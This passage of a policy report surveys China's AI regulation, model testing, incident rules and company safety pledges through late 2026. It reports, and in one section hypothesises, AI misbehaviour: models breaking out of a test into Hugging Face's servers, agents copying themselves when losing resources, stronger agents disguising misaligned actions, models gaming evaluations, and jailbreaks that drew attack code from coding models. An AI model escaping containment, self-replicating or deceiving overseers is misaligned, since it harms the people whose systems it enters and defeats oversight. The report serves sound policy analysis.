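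A test just before launch would also come late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and a Chinese model could do the same months before its developer files anything. A company might also use a powerful model only to speed up its own research and never file it. To cover these cases, the test would have to take place during training or before staff start using the model.

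The ethics review is the only binding step that comes early enough. MIIT and nine other bodies issued the measures on 2 April 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the draft had asked institutions to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit", and that the final text drops this condition. Institutions may pay an outside service centre to do the review, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The same centre may not do both reviews of one project.

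It is less clear what the reviewers will look for. The 2023 general rules on research ethics already required a second review for algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and for highly autonomous decision systems where health or safety is at stake. The second category could cover some dangerous agents, but neither category mentions weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication. CAICT and another state institute plan to write standards for assessing ethics risks, which could fill this gap. CAICT may also open its own service centre, and would then review projects for a fee under standards it helped to write.

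A company can also avoid the filing by releasing a model's weights. Under the present exemption for open release, a business that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights has to file it, but the company that trained and published the weights does not have to file them. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led two of the expert drafts of an AI law, discussed this exemption in *Science* in 2025 with co-authors from Alibaba, DeepSeek and elsewhere. According to Concordia AI's summary, they argue that Chinese regulation helps innovation by concentrating on service providers and exempting research and the open release of models. They also want "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, because misuse of open ones might cause extreme harm.

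### Labels, companions and agents

The labelling measures are the most technical of the content rules. A service that generates text, images, sound or video must add a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and warn viewers if they find one or suspect that AI made the content. App stores must ask developers whether their products generate content. No one may remove or forge a label. The labels help against fraud and fake news, but they don't stop a service from giving instructions for an attack.

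The CAC can turn a new concern into law quickly. It published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025 and, with four other agencies, a final version on 10 April 2026. AI Safety in China explains that the rules cover only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", with exceptions for tutoring and office tools. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They must offer several modes for different age groups and get a parent's consent for users under 14. They must also avoid content that could lead children to copy dangerous behaviour or develop extreme emotions.

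The CAC weakened the most expensive duty. The draft required a staff member to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked of suicide. The final rules require only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. A service with millions of lonely users would have needed a large crisis centre to comply with the draft. The CAC had similarly weakened a duty on the accuracy of generative AI in 2023. A duty to hold back an important model until it passed a test for deception would cost developers far more than either of these, so they would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

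Most of the detailed work on agents is still in standards. The joint document of May 2026 is a policy text, so it directs officials more than companies. An agent offered to the public and built on a generative model must comply with the 2023 measures, but these were written on the assumption that the main danger is what a system writes, and an agent can also delete files or send money.

TC260 is trying to close this gap. After OpenClaw, a popular autonomous agent, prompted a series of security warnings in early 2026, the committee published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats in how agents perceive, plan, remember and act. It proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years, and a general security framework will probably come first. The report mostly concerns data leaks, misuse of tools and failures that spread, but it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy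 and ways for people to intervene. These measures would become the first binding controls on agents' behaviour if regulators later made them a condition of filing.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 and added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI calls the article a policy signal and notes that it creates no new duties for developers.

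Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), rates the new clause much higher. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview about AI legislation, Zhi says it gives a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. Zhi has a point, since a ministry that wants to write rules on risk monitoring can now cite a law. But for companies, Concordia AI's reading is the one that matters, because a developer that never monitors its model for deception does not break Article 20.

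The revision affects AI companies more through its penalties. It raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for the gravest failures to protect a network or to remove banned information. Both duties predate modern AI. A developer therefore risks far more by letting hackers steal user data or leaving prohibited posts online than by skipping a test for dangerous capabilities, which the law does not require.

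### When someone sues over a chatbot's mistake

The Five-Year Plan left open who is to blame when an AI system causes harm, but the Supreme People's Court has since partly answered the question. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the court's opinion on AI disputes applies a test of fault to software, so the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault.

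The Hangzhou Internet Court had already reasoned this way in a small case. A chatbot gave a man incorrect information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and he sued. The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise on the company's behalf, and it dismissed the claim because the company had not been at fault. All language models give some false answers, and under strict liability any that caused a loss could have been grounds for a lawsuit.

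The official commentary on the Supreme Court's opinion adds that the more autonomous an AI system is, the greater the duty of care its developers and providers have relative to users. This seems right, because users have less control over a more autonomous system. A person who asks a chatbot for a draft can read it before sending it, but someone who tells an agent to "sort out my accounts" may not see a payment until it has been made.

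Yablonskaya reports that the standard is stricter for robots and other AI with a body. Chinese product law already holds makers liable for defective goods without proof of fault, and an injury caused by a robot looks much more like the result of a product defect than a chatbot's bad answer does. But this distinction may be awkward in practice, because the same model could run both a warehouse robot and an online agent, and the agent could easily do more damage.

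The fault test could also give voluntary standards more legal force. A judge deciding whether a developer was careless needs a standard to compare its conduct with, and TC260's documents are an obvious choice. A company that ignored the Framework's advice on limiting an agent's permissions might then lose a case even though the Framework is not binding. We don't yet know whether judges will use it this way. Lawsuits also come only after the harm, so they are poor protection against accidents too large for any company to pay for.

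### What the CAC punishes

The CAC's announcements broadly indicate its priorities. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the abuse of AI as part of its long-running series of internet clean-ups, Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"). The first phase targeted unregistered services, missing labels, and tools that copied people's faces or voices without permission. In June the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful information and dealt with about 3,700 accounts. The second phase targeted rumours, pornography, impersonation and fake accounts.

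These totals combine cases ranging from a deleted post to a closed app, so they are a poor measure of how severe the penalties were. Individual cases suggest that many were mild. In 2024, after an AI writing website produced prohibited content, a local office in Chongqing warned its operator and made the operator switch off the writing function for 15 days.

The authorities therefore enforce the duties to file, label, keep out banned content and not impersonate people. Such a notice could not cite a company for failing to test whether its model can replicate itself or help with weapons, because the company would have broken no rule. New drafts also deal with applications that already cause trouble on phones or roads. On 29 July 2026 the CAC published a draft law on cyberbullying that includes abuse with AI tools, as AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse*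 (2026) reports. In August the government sent the legislature a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a safety system for self-driving cars, according to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026).

### How far the law has moved towards frontier models

Binding law in China still concerns content and applications much more than the most capable models. The strongest evidence is that a small company must file for a public poetry chatbot, while a large company need not file for a dangerous model it uses only internally. A law aimed at frontier risk would base duties on a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it, as TC260's 2024 registration proposal did, but no binding rule has done so.

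The ethics review is the most important sign of change, because it is already binding and applies to projects before any public launch. The Supreme Court's reasoning on autonomy is also significant, because it considers what a system can do by itself. TC260's planned standards for agents are more technically detailed, but they are voluntary and mostly unfinished.

The filing system could change faster than any of these. Officials could ask for a biosecurity or self-replication test in the self-assessment without a new law, either by revising the standard or by telling provincial offices what they expect to see. Chinese officials already examine models before the public can use them, as many Western advocates of frontier regulation want their own governments to do. A test added this way would not cover internal use or models released only as weights, but it would cover most of the chatbots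 that Chinese people use.

### The long debate over an AI law

In 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first full proposal that August. Its main idea was a "negative list" of risky AI products that would need a licence, while all others would face less oversight. In 2024 a group around the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft that would place special duties on "critical AI".

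By 2025 the government was no longer in a hurry to pass an AI law. The legislative plans for that year kept AI on the agenda but gave no sign of a law soon, according to *AI Safety in China #21*. Late that year Zhou Hui, who had led the CASS draft, called for faster progress in an essay that Concordia AI summarised. Zhou describes the existing system as a patchwork of lofty principles and low-ranking rules, with weak implementation and unclear authority. He rejects developing AI first and regulating it later, and thinks a country without its own AI law will have less say over international rules.

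Zhou's boldest proposal is a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of a particular high-risk technology. He cites leading scientists who fear that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and wants strict conditions to keep officials from abusing the power. An explicit power would save time in an emergency by settling who decides and on what evidence, even though the Chinese government can arguably already stop companies from doing almost anything. The conditions would also protect companies from an official who merely dislikes a product.

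In April 2026 a third group, at Nanjing University, proposed a "basic law" of 13 pages, compared with about 30 in the earlier drafts. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants separate laws on risk, innovation and AI in the public sector to follow. The draft would ban uses such as large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors, and would set different duties for developers, providers, deployers and users. Articles 48 to 51 would restrict the state's own use of AI, as AI Safety in China notes. Few official texts address that issue, and these articles may be the part of the draft least likely to become law.

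Two articles in state media that month disagreed, one arguing that conditions for a single law were "not ripe" and the other that a systematic law was "not advisable". They warned that a statute could be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers have not reached a consensus.

Legal Daily's interview with Zhi best explains why the legislature has moved piece by piece. Chinese lawmakers favour what they call "small, fast and nimble" rules, and regulate the most urgent problems first. Zhi argues that hospitals, cars and chatbots differ so much that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local experiments can supply experience for a later national law. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state news agency's magazine Liaowang, likewise describes local AI legislation as scouting the way for national safety rules.

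Zhi would delay an AI law until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how well the present rules work. The last two conditions are reasonable, but the first could postpone a law forever because researchers disagree about where AI is going. The piecemeal approach also suits visible harms better than rare catastrophes. Regulators learned about deepfakes and delivery algorithms from thousands of complaints, but they would not want to wait for an escaped model to cause harm before they learned about that risk. Zhi acknowledges the drawbacks of low-ranking rules and recommends moving algorithm filing and safety assessment into higher-ranking law over the next three to five years.

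### Where the law stands in December 2026

Official language became firmer during 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised only to speed up research on AI legislation. On 11 May the State Council's yearly plan called for faster progress on "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI". The legislature's plan, published the same day, was more cautious. As Legal Daily quotes it, the bodies concerned should do research and drafting, and lawmakers would consider the result "as circumstances permit". On 31 July an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the government would speed up the AI Law's legislative process, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).

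The fullest statement came on 3 November, at an NDRC press conference on the Five-Year Plan. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, announced faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, which would provide the main framework of the legal system for AI. The government would also complete legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and the most important uses of AI. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the full life cycle of AI. National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports the remarks at length.

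Wang explicitly called preventing safety risks the common duty of government departments, industry organisations, companies and the public, and described a role for each. Departments should coordinate and recognise one another's inspection results, while industry bodies should agree on rules for their members. Companies should disclose risks promptly and voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities. The public is only offered courses and lectures on AI.

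For companies, Wang said that the government would "push" (tuidong, 推动) them to report. That is not an obligation, and Wang mentioned no deadline or fine. It would be a major change if the AI law made reporting a duty and clearly defined an incident, because a developer would then have to tell the state about a model that escaped its test environment even if no customer had noticed. Wang also promised transition periods, lower compliance costs and more sandboxes. One would expect this mixture from the NDRC, whose main job is growth. A law that the NDRC has a leading part in writing will probably be friendlier to developers than one the CAC wrote alone.

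China still had no national AI law when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on the press conference the next day. Another group of scholars, at Zhejiang University, had produced its own draft in October. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists no AI law among those the legislature's Standing Committee adopted on 6 November, when it also ratified the agreement on WAICO. Chinese bills normally go through three readings, and the Standing Committee meets about every two months, so an AI law is unlikely to take effect until well into 2027.

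Work on data is moving sooner. On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft opinions for comment, with 12 measures on data for AI. According to Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026), the draft covers property rights in training data, payment for data, liability in data transfers, and controls on risks from the output of AI companies' systems. Even in final form, such opinions would guide officials and courts but would not create fines.

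## How models are tested and incidents handled

Xi's request for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response now appears in most major Chinese texts on AI, but no single agency runs all three. Companies, institutes and regulators each do part of the work, mostly through voluntary tests and guidance.

| Part of the formula | What exists | Who runs it | What sets it in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
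| Technical monitoring | Tests of models, a published risk index, and companies' own watch over running services | Companies, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI | A company's filing or its decision to register for a test; otherwise the testers' own plans |
| Early warning | Public alerts about flaws in AI software, and automatic alarms inside companies | Cybersecurity authorities and companies | Someone finds a flaw or an attack |
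| Emergency response | TC260's guidelines of September 2025 | Service providers, who report to regulators | Something goes wrong in a service |

The public alerts have mostly concerned ordinary software flaws. CAICT (2026), in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report on AI safety in industry, gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers. Companies that used it to run DeepSeek's models left a network port open with no password by default, so strangers could steal data, feed the system false information or knock it offline. The National Cybersecurity Notification Centre, which is under the police ministry, issued a warning. The warnings about OpenClaw in early 2026 were similar. Such alerts help anyone who runs the software, but finding out whether a new model has become better at writing attack code requires testing the model itself.

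### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT, MIIT's research academy, began its safety tests in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. Its most worrying results concern coding models. It tested 15 of them in 2025, all with open weights. The ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, lists nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

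Concordia AI describes three kinds of task. In the first, a tester asks for a program in ordinary language. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. In the second, the tester supplies code and asks for a malicious rewrite, which the models resisted 53.7% of the time. In the third, the tester asks a model to explain code. The models made mistakes here too, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower. Overall, CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

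These refusal rates probably overstate the real protection, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less. On the other hand, the tests don't measure how much a criminal gains from the models, since plenty of attack code is already online. CAICT's ratings also combine misuse with malfunctions such as hallucinations and faulty code, so a "high" rating may partly reflect bad programming. CAICT anonymised most of its results, which makes them much less useful to a bank choosing between two models.

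The tests also don't show whether the code would work against a defended network. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built a benchmark called PACEbench to test this. A model has to work out which of several machines are vulnerable, combine several attacks and get past real defences. Seven frontier models managed some simple tasks with a single flaw but did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious traffic. The researchers concluded in 2025 that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers.

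CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July 2026, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests cover coding models, AI smartphones, platforms for developing models, and agents that automate security work. Registration is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can decline to register.

CAICT observed in its November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to look for frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones check whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values. For example, CAICT and Ant Group examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, where testers might also catch a model planning to deceive someone. They found that 6% of the reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk.

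CAICT's January 2026 report describes such methods: confusing a model about whether it is being tested, disguising a test for hidden abilities as a routine task, and monitoring a model's reasoning together with its answers. The examples all come from Western organisations, including Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI. The figures the report gives from CAICT's own testing are hallucination rates, which were above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle other media such as images.

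### The benchmark begun under MIIT

A second institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, announced a new safety benchmark on 13 July 2026, four days before Xi's Shanghai speech. The centre said that current frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that industry required a standard testing platform (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). It was still recruiting companies and experts to help build the benchmark, so there were no test results to report.

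The planned benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre wants to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated "fuzzing", in which a program sends a system large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to find failures. The tests are meant to catch hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards).

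The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard for generative AI, so the centre is probably turning that standard's list into a shared test. This would help companies, which now write their own test questions, and officials who want to compare products. It would add little to testing for frontier risks, because it mainly checks how a model behaves towards its users. A model could do well on all six dimensions and still be able to take down a power grid. "Value alignment" in a Chinese benchmark is likely to include core socialist values, although it sounds like the dimension closest to researchers' concern about misaligned AI.

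### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has come closest to creating a Chinese test for catastrophic risk. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. That month the laboratory also published an analysis that applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on deception or weapons. The laboratory used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software.

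The framework sets two thresholds for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning sign, and a red line marks a danger that the developer should not tolerate. A model below both lines is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with continued monitoring. A model between the lines is in the yellow zone and needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The framework is much more specific than Xi's call for early warning because it connects a test result to a decision, but no regulator requires developers to follow it.

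The first round covered cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, the evaluators could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone.

An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), followed in February 2026. It cites the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should advance together, like a line rising at 45 degrees. The update covers newer models, proposes practical remedies for each risk, and pays more attention to agents, including ones that add to their own memory and tools as they work and may develop unsafe behavior. It covers only five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the biological and chemical risks. The second omission is unfortunate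 because the first round had left the question of weapons open.

The laboratory's work on self-replication shows that results depend heavily on how a test is designed. In a separate study, its researchers put 21 models in charge of simulated computer systems. In one scenario, a sudden rise in demand overloaded the system, and in the other, the model was losing the resources it ran on. The researchers checked whether each model identified the need to act, chose to copy itself, produced a working copy, and confirmed that the copy had done its job. Concordia AI reports that more than half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

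This result is compatible with a first round in which no red lines were crossed, though it sounds much worse. Engineers routinely start another copy of a program to handle heavy demand. It is a problem if a model does so without permission, but that doesn't necessarily indicate self-preservation. The second scenario is more worrying because the copy protects the agent itself. Neither scenario shows how often a model would do this in ordinary use, or whether it could keep a copy running on somebody else's computers.

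The zones are also limited because the evaluators chose the thresholds themselves. Outside laboratories usually get a model only when the public does, so a red result might come too late to stop the launch.

### Concordia AI's risk index

The most regular measurements come from outside the government. In November 2025, Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Concordia AI describes it as the first Chinese monitoring platform to focus on catastrophic risks.

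For each of these, a model gets a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or tells the truth. The risk index rises with capability and falls with safety, so a developer has to make more capable models safer to keep the index from going up. Suppose the index is the capability score multiplied by the fraction of safety points the model misses. This is a simplification, not Concordia AI's own formula. A model that scores 40 for capability and 80 out of 100 for safety gets 40 × 0.2, or 8. If its successor scores 60 for capability and the same for safety, the index rises to 12. The successor would need a safety score of about 87 to bring the index back to 8.

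The first report found that this was not happening. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest index reached by any model rose over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattack and 17% for chemical risks. Each figure tracks only the riskiest model so far, so one careless developer can raise it while others improve. The GPT and Claude models stayed low on all four risks. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell on cyberattack, biological and chemical risks. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply on biological risks, as did xAI's Grok on loss of control.

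Much of the increase came from greater capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, the top score rose from 25 to 40 in a year. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Safeguards varied widely. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones on these tests.

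The loss-of-control score is the hardest to interpret. Concordia AI bases it partly on MASK, an honesty benchmark on which only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Testing honesty is a sensible way to get early warning, because a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or actions. But it measures the risk of losing control only indirectly, since an honest model could still exceed its instructions and truthfully report it. The results may also be misleading if a deceptive model behaves well because it recognises the test.

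Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026, published in May, found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that refusals are easier to train. A developer can collect thousands of dangerous questions and reward the model for declining to answer, but listing every way an agent might deceive its operator is much harder. Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to work on refusals, because the filing system tests for refusals but not for deception.

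The July update gives no reason to think that this gap has closed. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July, and reported in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Greater capability alone can raise the indices that much, and the new version may also measure risk differently, so the rise does not prove that models became less honest or harder to control. But if safeguards were catching up, one would expect the indices to fall.

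### TC260's guidelines for emergencies

TC260 opened a two-week consultation on draft emergency guidelines in December 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Closed consultation on TC260 guide to generated artificial intelligence service security*). TC260 adopted the final version on 15 September 2025 and published it a week later. The guidelines are voluntary and mainly address companies that provide generative AI services. They also set out measures for government agencies, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

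MLex counts ten categories of incident. Concordia AI groups them under three headings: harmful or illegal content, data security, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. A chatbot that teaches someone how to hack counts as a content incident. To grade an incident, a company considers how important the affected service or data is, how much business it has lost and how much harm society has suffered. There are four levels:

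- Level 1, especially major, such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.
- Level 2, major, such as a mass leak of sensitive personal data.
- Level 3, significant.
- Level 4, general.

Before an incident, the company should set up a response team, decide who has to be told at each stage, hold drills and keep its test questions up to date. While the service runs, it should monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as network traffic, with automatic alarms. When an incident occurs, the company grades it, activates its plan and contains the damage, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model. It must notify regulators of significant incidents. Afterwards, it audits the incident and revises its plans and training.

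Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) presents the guidelines in its headline as a content control tool. That is a little narrow, since much of the document covers leaks and attacks, but the example for the highest level does concern information. On frontier risks, Concordia AI found only brief references to cyberattacks that use AI, and none to other dangerous forms of misuse or to loss of control. It still thinks the procedures could later help with such risks. This is plausible for the response teams and reporting channels, which a company would need in any emergency. The grading would need more work because it measures damage after the fact, and a model that only copied itself to a rented server would have caused no business loss or social harm.

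Four months after the guidelines came out, CAICT reported that industry still had no commonly accepted procedure for finding, reporting, assessing and fixing AI risks. It said some risks kept spreading because companies had assessed them late or fixed them incompletely. Information about flaws and past cases was scattered across companies, with no platform for sharing it. MIIT has taken the subject to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN telecommunications agency. ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), a draft dated 24 August, lists the ministry among its sources and is also about generative AI services.

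### Ways to stop an agent

TC260's spring 2026 report on agents comes closer to addressing loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, two of its recommended measures suggest some concern about this risk. These are limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene while it is working. Under such limits, an agent might be allowed to draft a payment but not send it. The planned standards would add security tests for agents and rules for how agents connect and work together.

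Researchers at Tianjin University have built and tested AIR, a system that monitors an agent as it works and intervenes when it detects an incident. AIR guides the agent through limiting and repairing the damage, then writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. In tests with coding agents, robots and agents that operate a computer, its success rates for detecting incidents, repairing the damage and removing the cause were each above 90%.

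However, AIR uses the agent's own tools, so it suits an agent that has made a mistake and will accept correction. A team at Fudan University found that weaker agents tend to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguise misaligned actions as legitimate. The stronger agents would need an off switch they can't interfere with.

### An agent that leaves its test environment

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen gives an unreleased agent a hacking exercise on an isolated network. The agent finds a flaw in the isolation, reaches the internet, breaks into a company that stores software for other businesses, and copies the private files of 200 customers. Meanwhile, a cloud company, the service provider, is selling an agent built on an earlier version of the same model. This hypothetical case closely follows what OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

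The developer would act first. TC260's guidelines do not directly apply to it, because its agent is not yet part of a service. If it followed them anyway, it would call in its response team, cut the agent off from the network, grade the incident, report it if it was serious enough, and audit the test. But the incident might be graded only third or fourth level, since 200 customers' files are far from a mass leak. General rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most companies four hours to report a serious one to the provincial office of the CAC. Those rules also judge severity by the damage done, and this case would probably fall below their threshold. TC260's guidelines do not address whether the developer should stop training the model, or when it could safely resume.

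The cloud company's service is still working normally, so it has no incident to report. The company would be wise to reduce its agent's permissions and test whether the earlier version behaves the same way. If a customer's agent then broke into another system, the guidelines would clearly apply, and the company would have to notify regulators and contain the damage, possibly by suspending the service. But the company may not know about the escape, because the guidelines don't specifically require the developer to warn companies that use related models, and there is no shared platform where it could look this up.

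CNCERT would most likely treat the case as a network intrusion. It could help the victim fix the flaw, check whether other companies have it and publish a warning, which is ordinary work for a national emergency response centre. It would have more trouble finding out why the agent left its test, which would require the agent's instructions, a record of its actions and probably the model itself. The guidelines have no procedure for investigating a loss of control, so CNCERT would depend on the developer's cooperation.

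The CAC would receive any report and could coordinate with the police and MIIT. It has clear power to order the cloud company to correct or suspend its public service. Its power over the developer's unreleased model is less clear. It could act on the break-in under general cybersecurity law, but there is no published threshold for halting work on a model because of how the model behaved. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines could serve as that threshold. Zhou Hui's proposed "safety valve" would create the legal power to halt work, but the State Council would hold it.

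According to ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan told an interviewer that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Zhang said the system depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

The United States also had no procedure ready for the real case. According to Last Week in AI, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and published new development standards on 18 August. On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve all its records of the incident. All these steps came after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A Chinese developer in the same position might have less reason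 to disclose a break-in, since officials could suspend its other products and no rule clearly requires it to report an escape that did little damage.

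## What companies have promised and done, and the question of open weights

Chinese law leaves tests for deception and dangerous abilities to developers, so much depends on what companies do voluntarily. Many have signed safety pledges, but these are vague and hard for outsiders to check. The pledges had little influence on the most specific steps companies took in 2026. Open-weight models are the hardest problem, because a developer cannot fix or withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

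### The Safety Commitments of 2024 and 2025

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies, including most of China's leading developers, endorsed a set of promises from the AI Industry Alliance, the body that helps CAICT recruit companies for its tests. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud company signed, as did the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. The other seven were SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile.

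Under the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each company promises to:

1. Appoint a safety leader and a specialised team, define "realistic" limits for risk, and take appropriate measures for open-source projects.
2. Test models before releasing or updating them, including with red teams.
3. Protect training data against poisoning, and users' data against theft.
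4. Look for weaknesses in its software and hardware, and prepare for incidents.
5. Tell the public what a model can do, where it fails and what risks it carries.
6. Do research on frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings.

The first promise lets each company choose its own limits and does not commit the company to any specific action when a model exceeds them. The second gives priority to how models perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention cyberattacks, weapons or deception, so a company could keep it by checking that its chatbot gives sound medical advice.

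Unlike the organizers of many voluntary pledges, CAICT followed up. It asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. According to Concordia AI, it referred them to two American examples, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which link the results of dangerous-capability tests to stronger safeguards. CAICT and the alliance then published short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these rather generic, with little detail about any single company. They therefore don't show whether, say, Baidu has ever delayed a model because of a test.

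CnAISDA, the network of institutes that represents China to foreign AI safety institutes, released a new version of the promises at WAIC in July 2025. The first five stayed the same. In the sixth, companies now also promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to study how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. But the new text does not define frontier risks, and it drops the references to agents and robots, just before agents became the regulators' main new worry. A seventh promise commits companies to taking part in international discussions of safety. Five companies joined, none of them a leading developer of large models: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi-Anxin.

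It is not entirely clear whether DeepSeek signed this version. AI Frontiers describes it as conspicuously absent from the second round, but Concordia AI reports that the official website shows five new companies joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Both can be right if the website also lists companies that endorsed only the first text. DeepSeek would then remain committed to its earlier promises without having made the new ones. This would change little in practice, since most of the promises are identical, but it would suggest that China's best-known AI start-up saw little to gain from signing again.

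### The Seoul promises

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have also signed the more demanding Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework that defines what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published its framework.

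In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that companies around the world had a patchy record of meeting the Seoul commitments, and that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. This is still the best available finding, since there seems to be no newer public audit, but it may no longer be true of all three companies.

Evidence from the following year does not suggest much change. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in July 2026 with Chinese developers and people close to the regulators. Frontier laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, which they already found burdensome, and not as a research priority of their own. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. If companies mainly do what the rules require, and the rules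 are mainly about content, they will probably neglect a promise about catastrophic risk that no Chinese official enforces.

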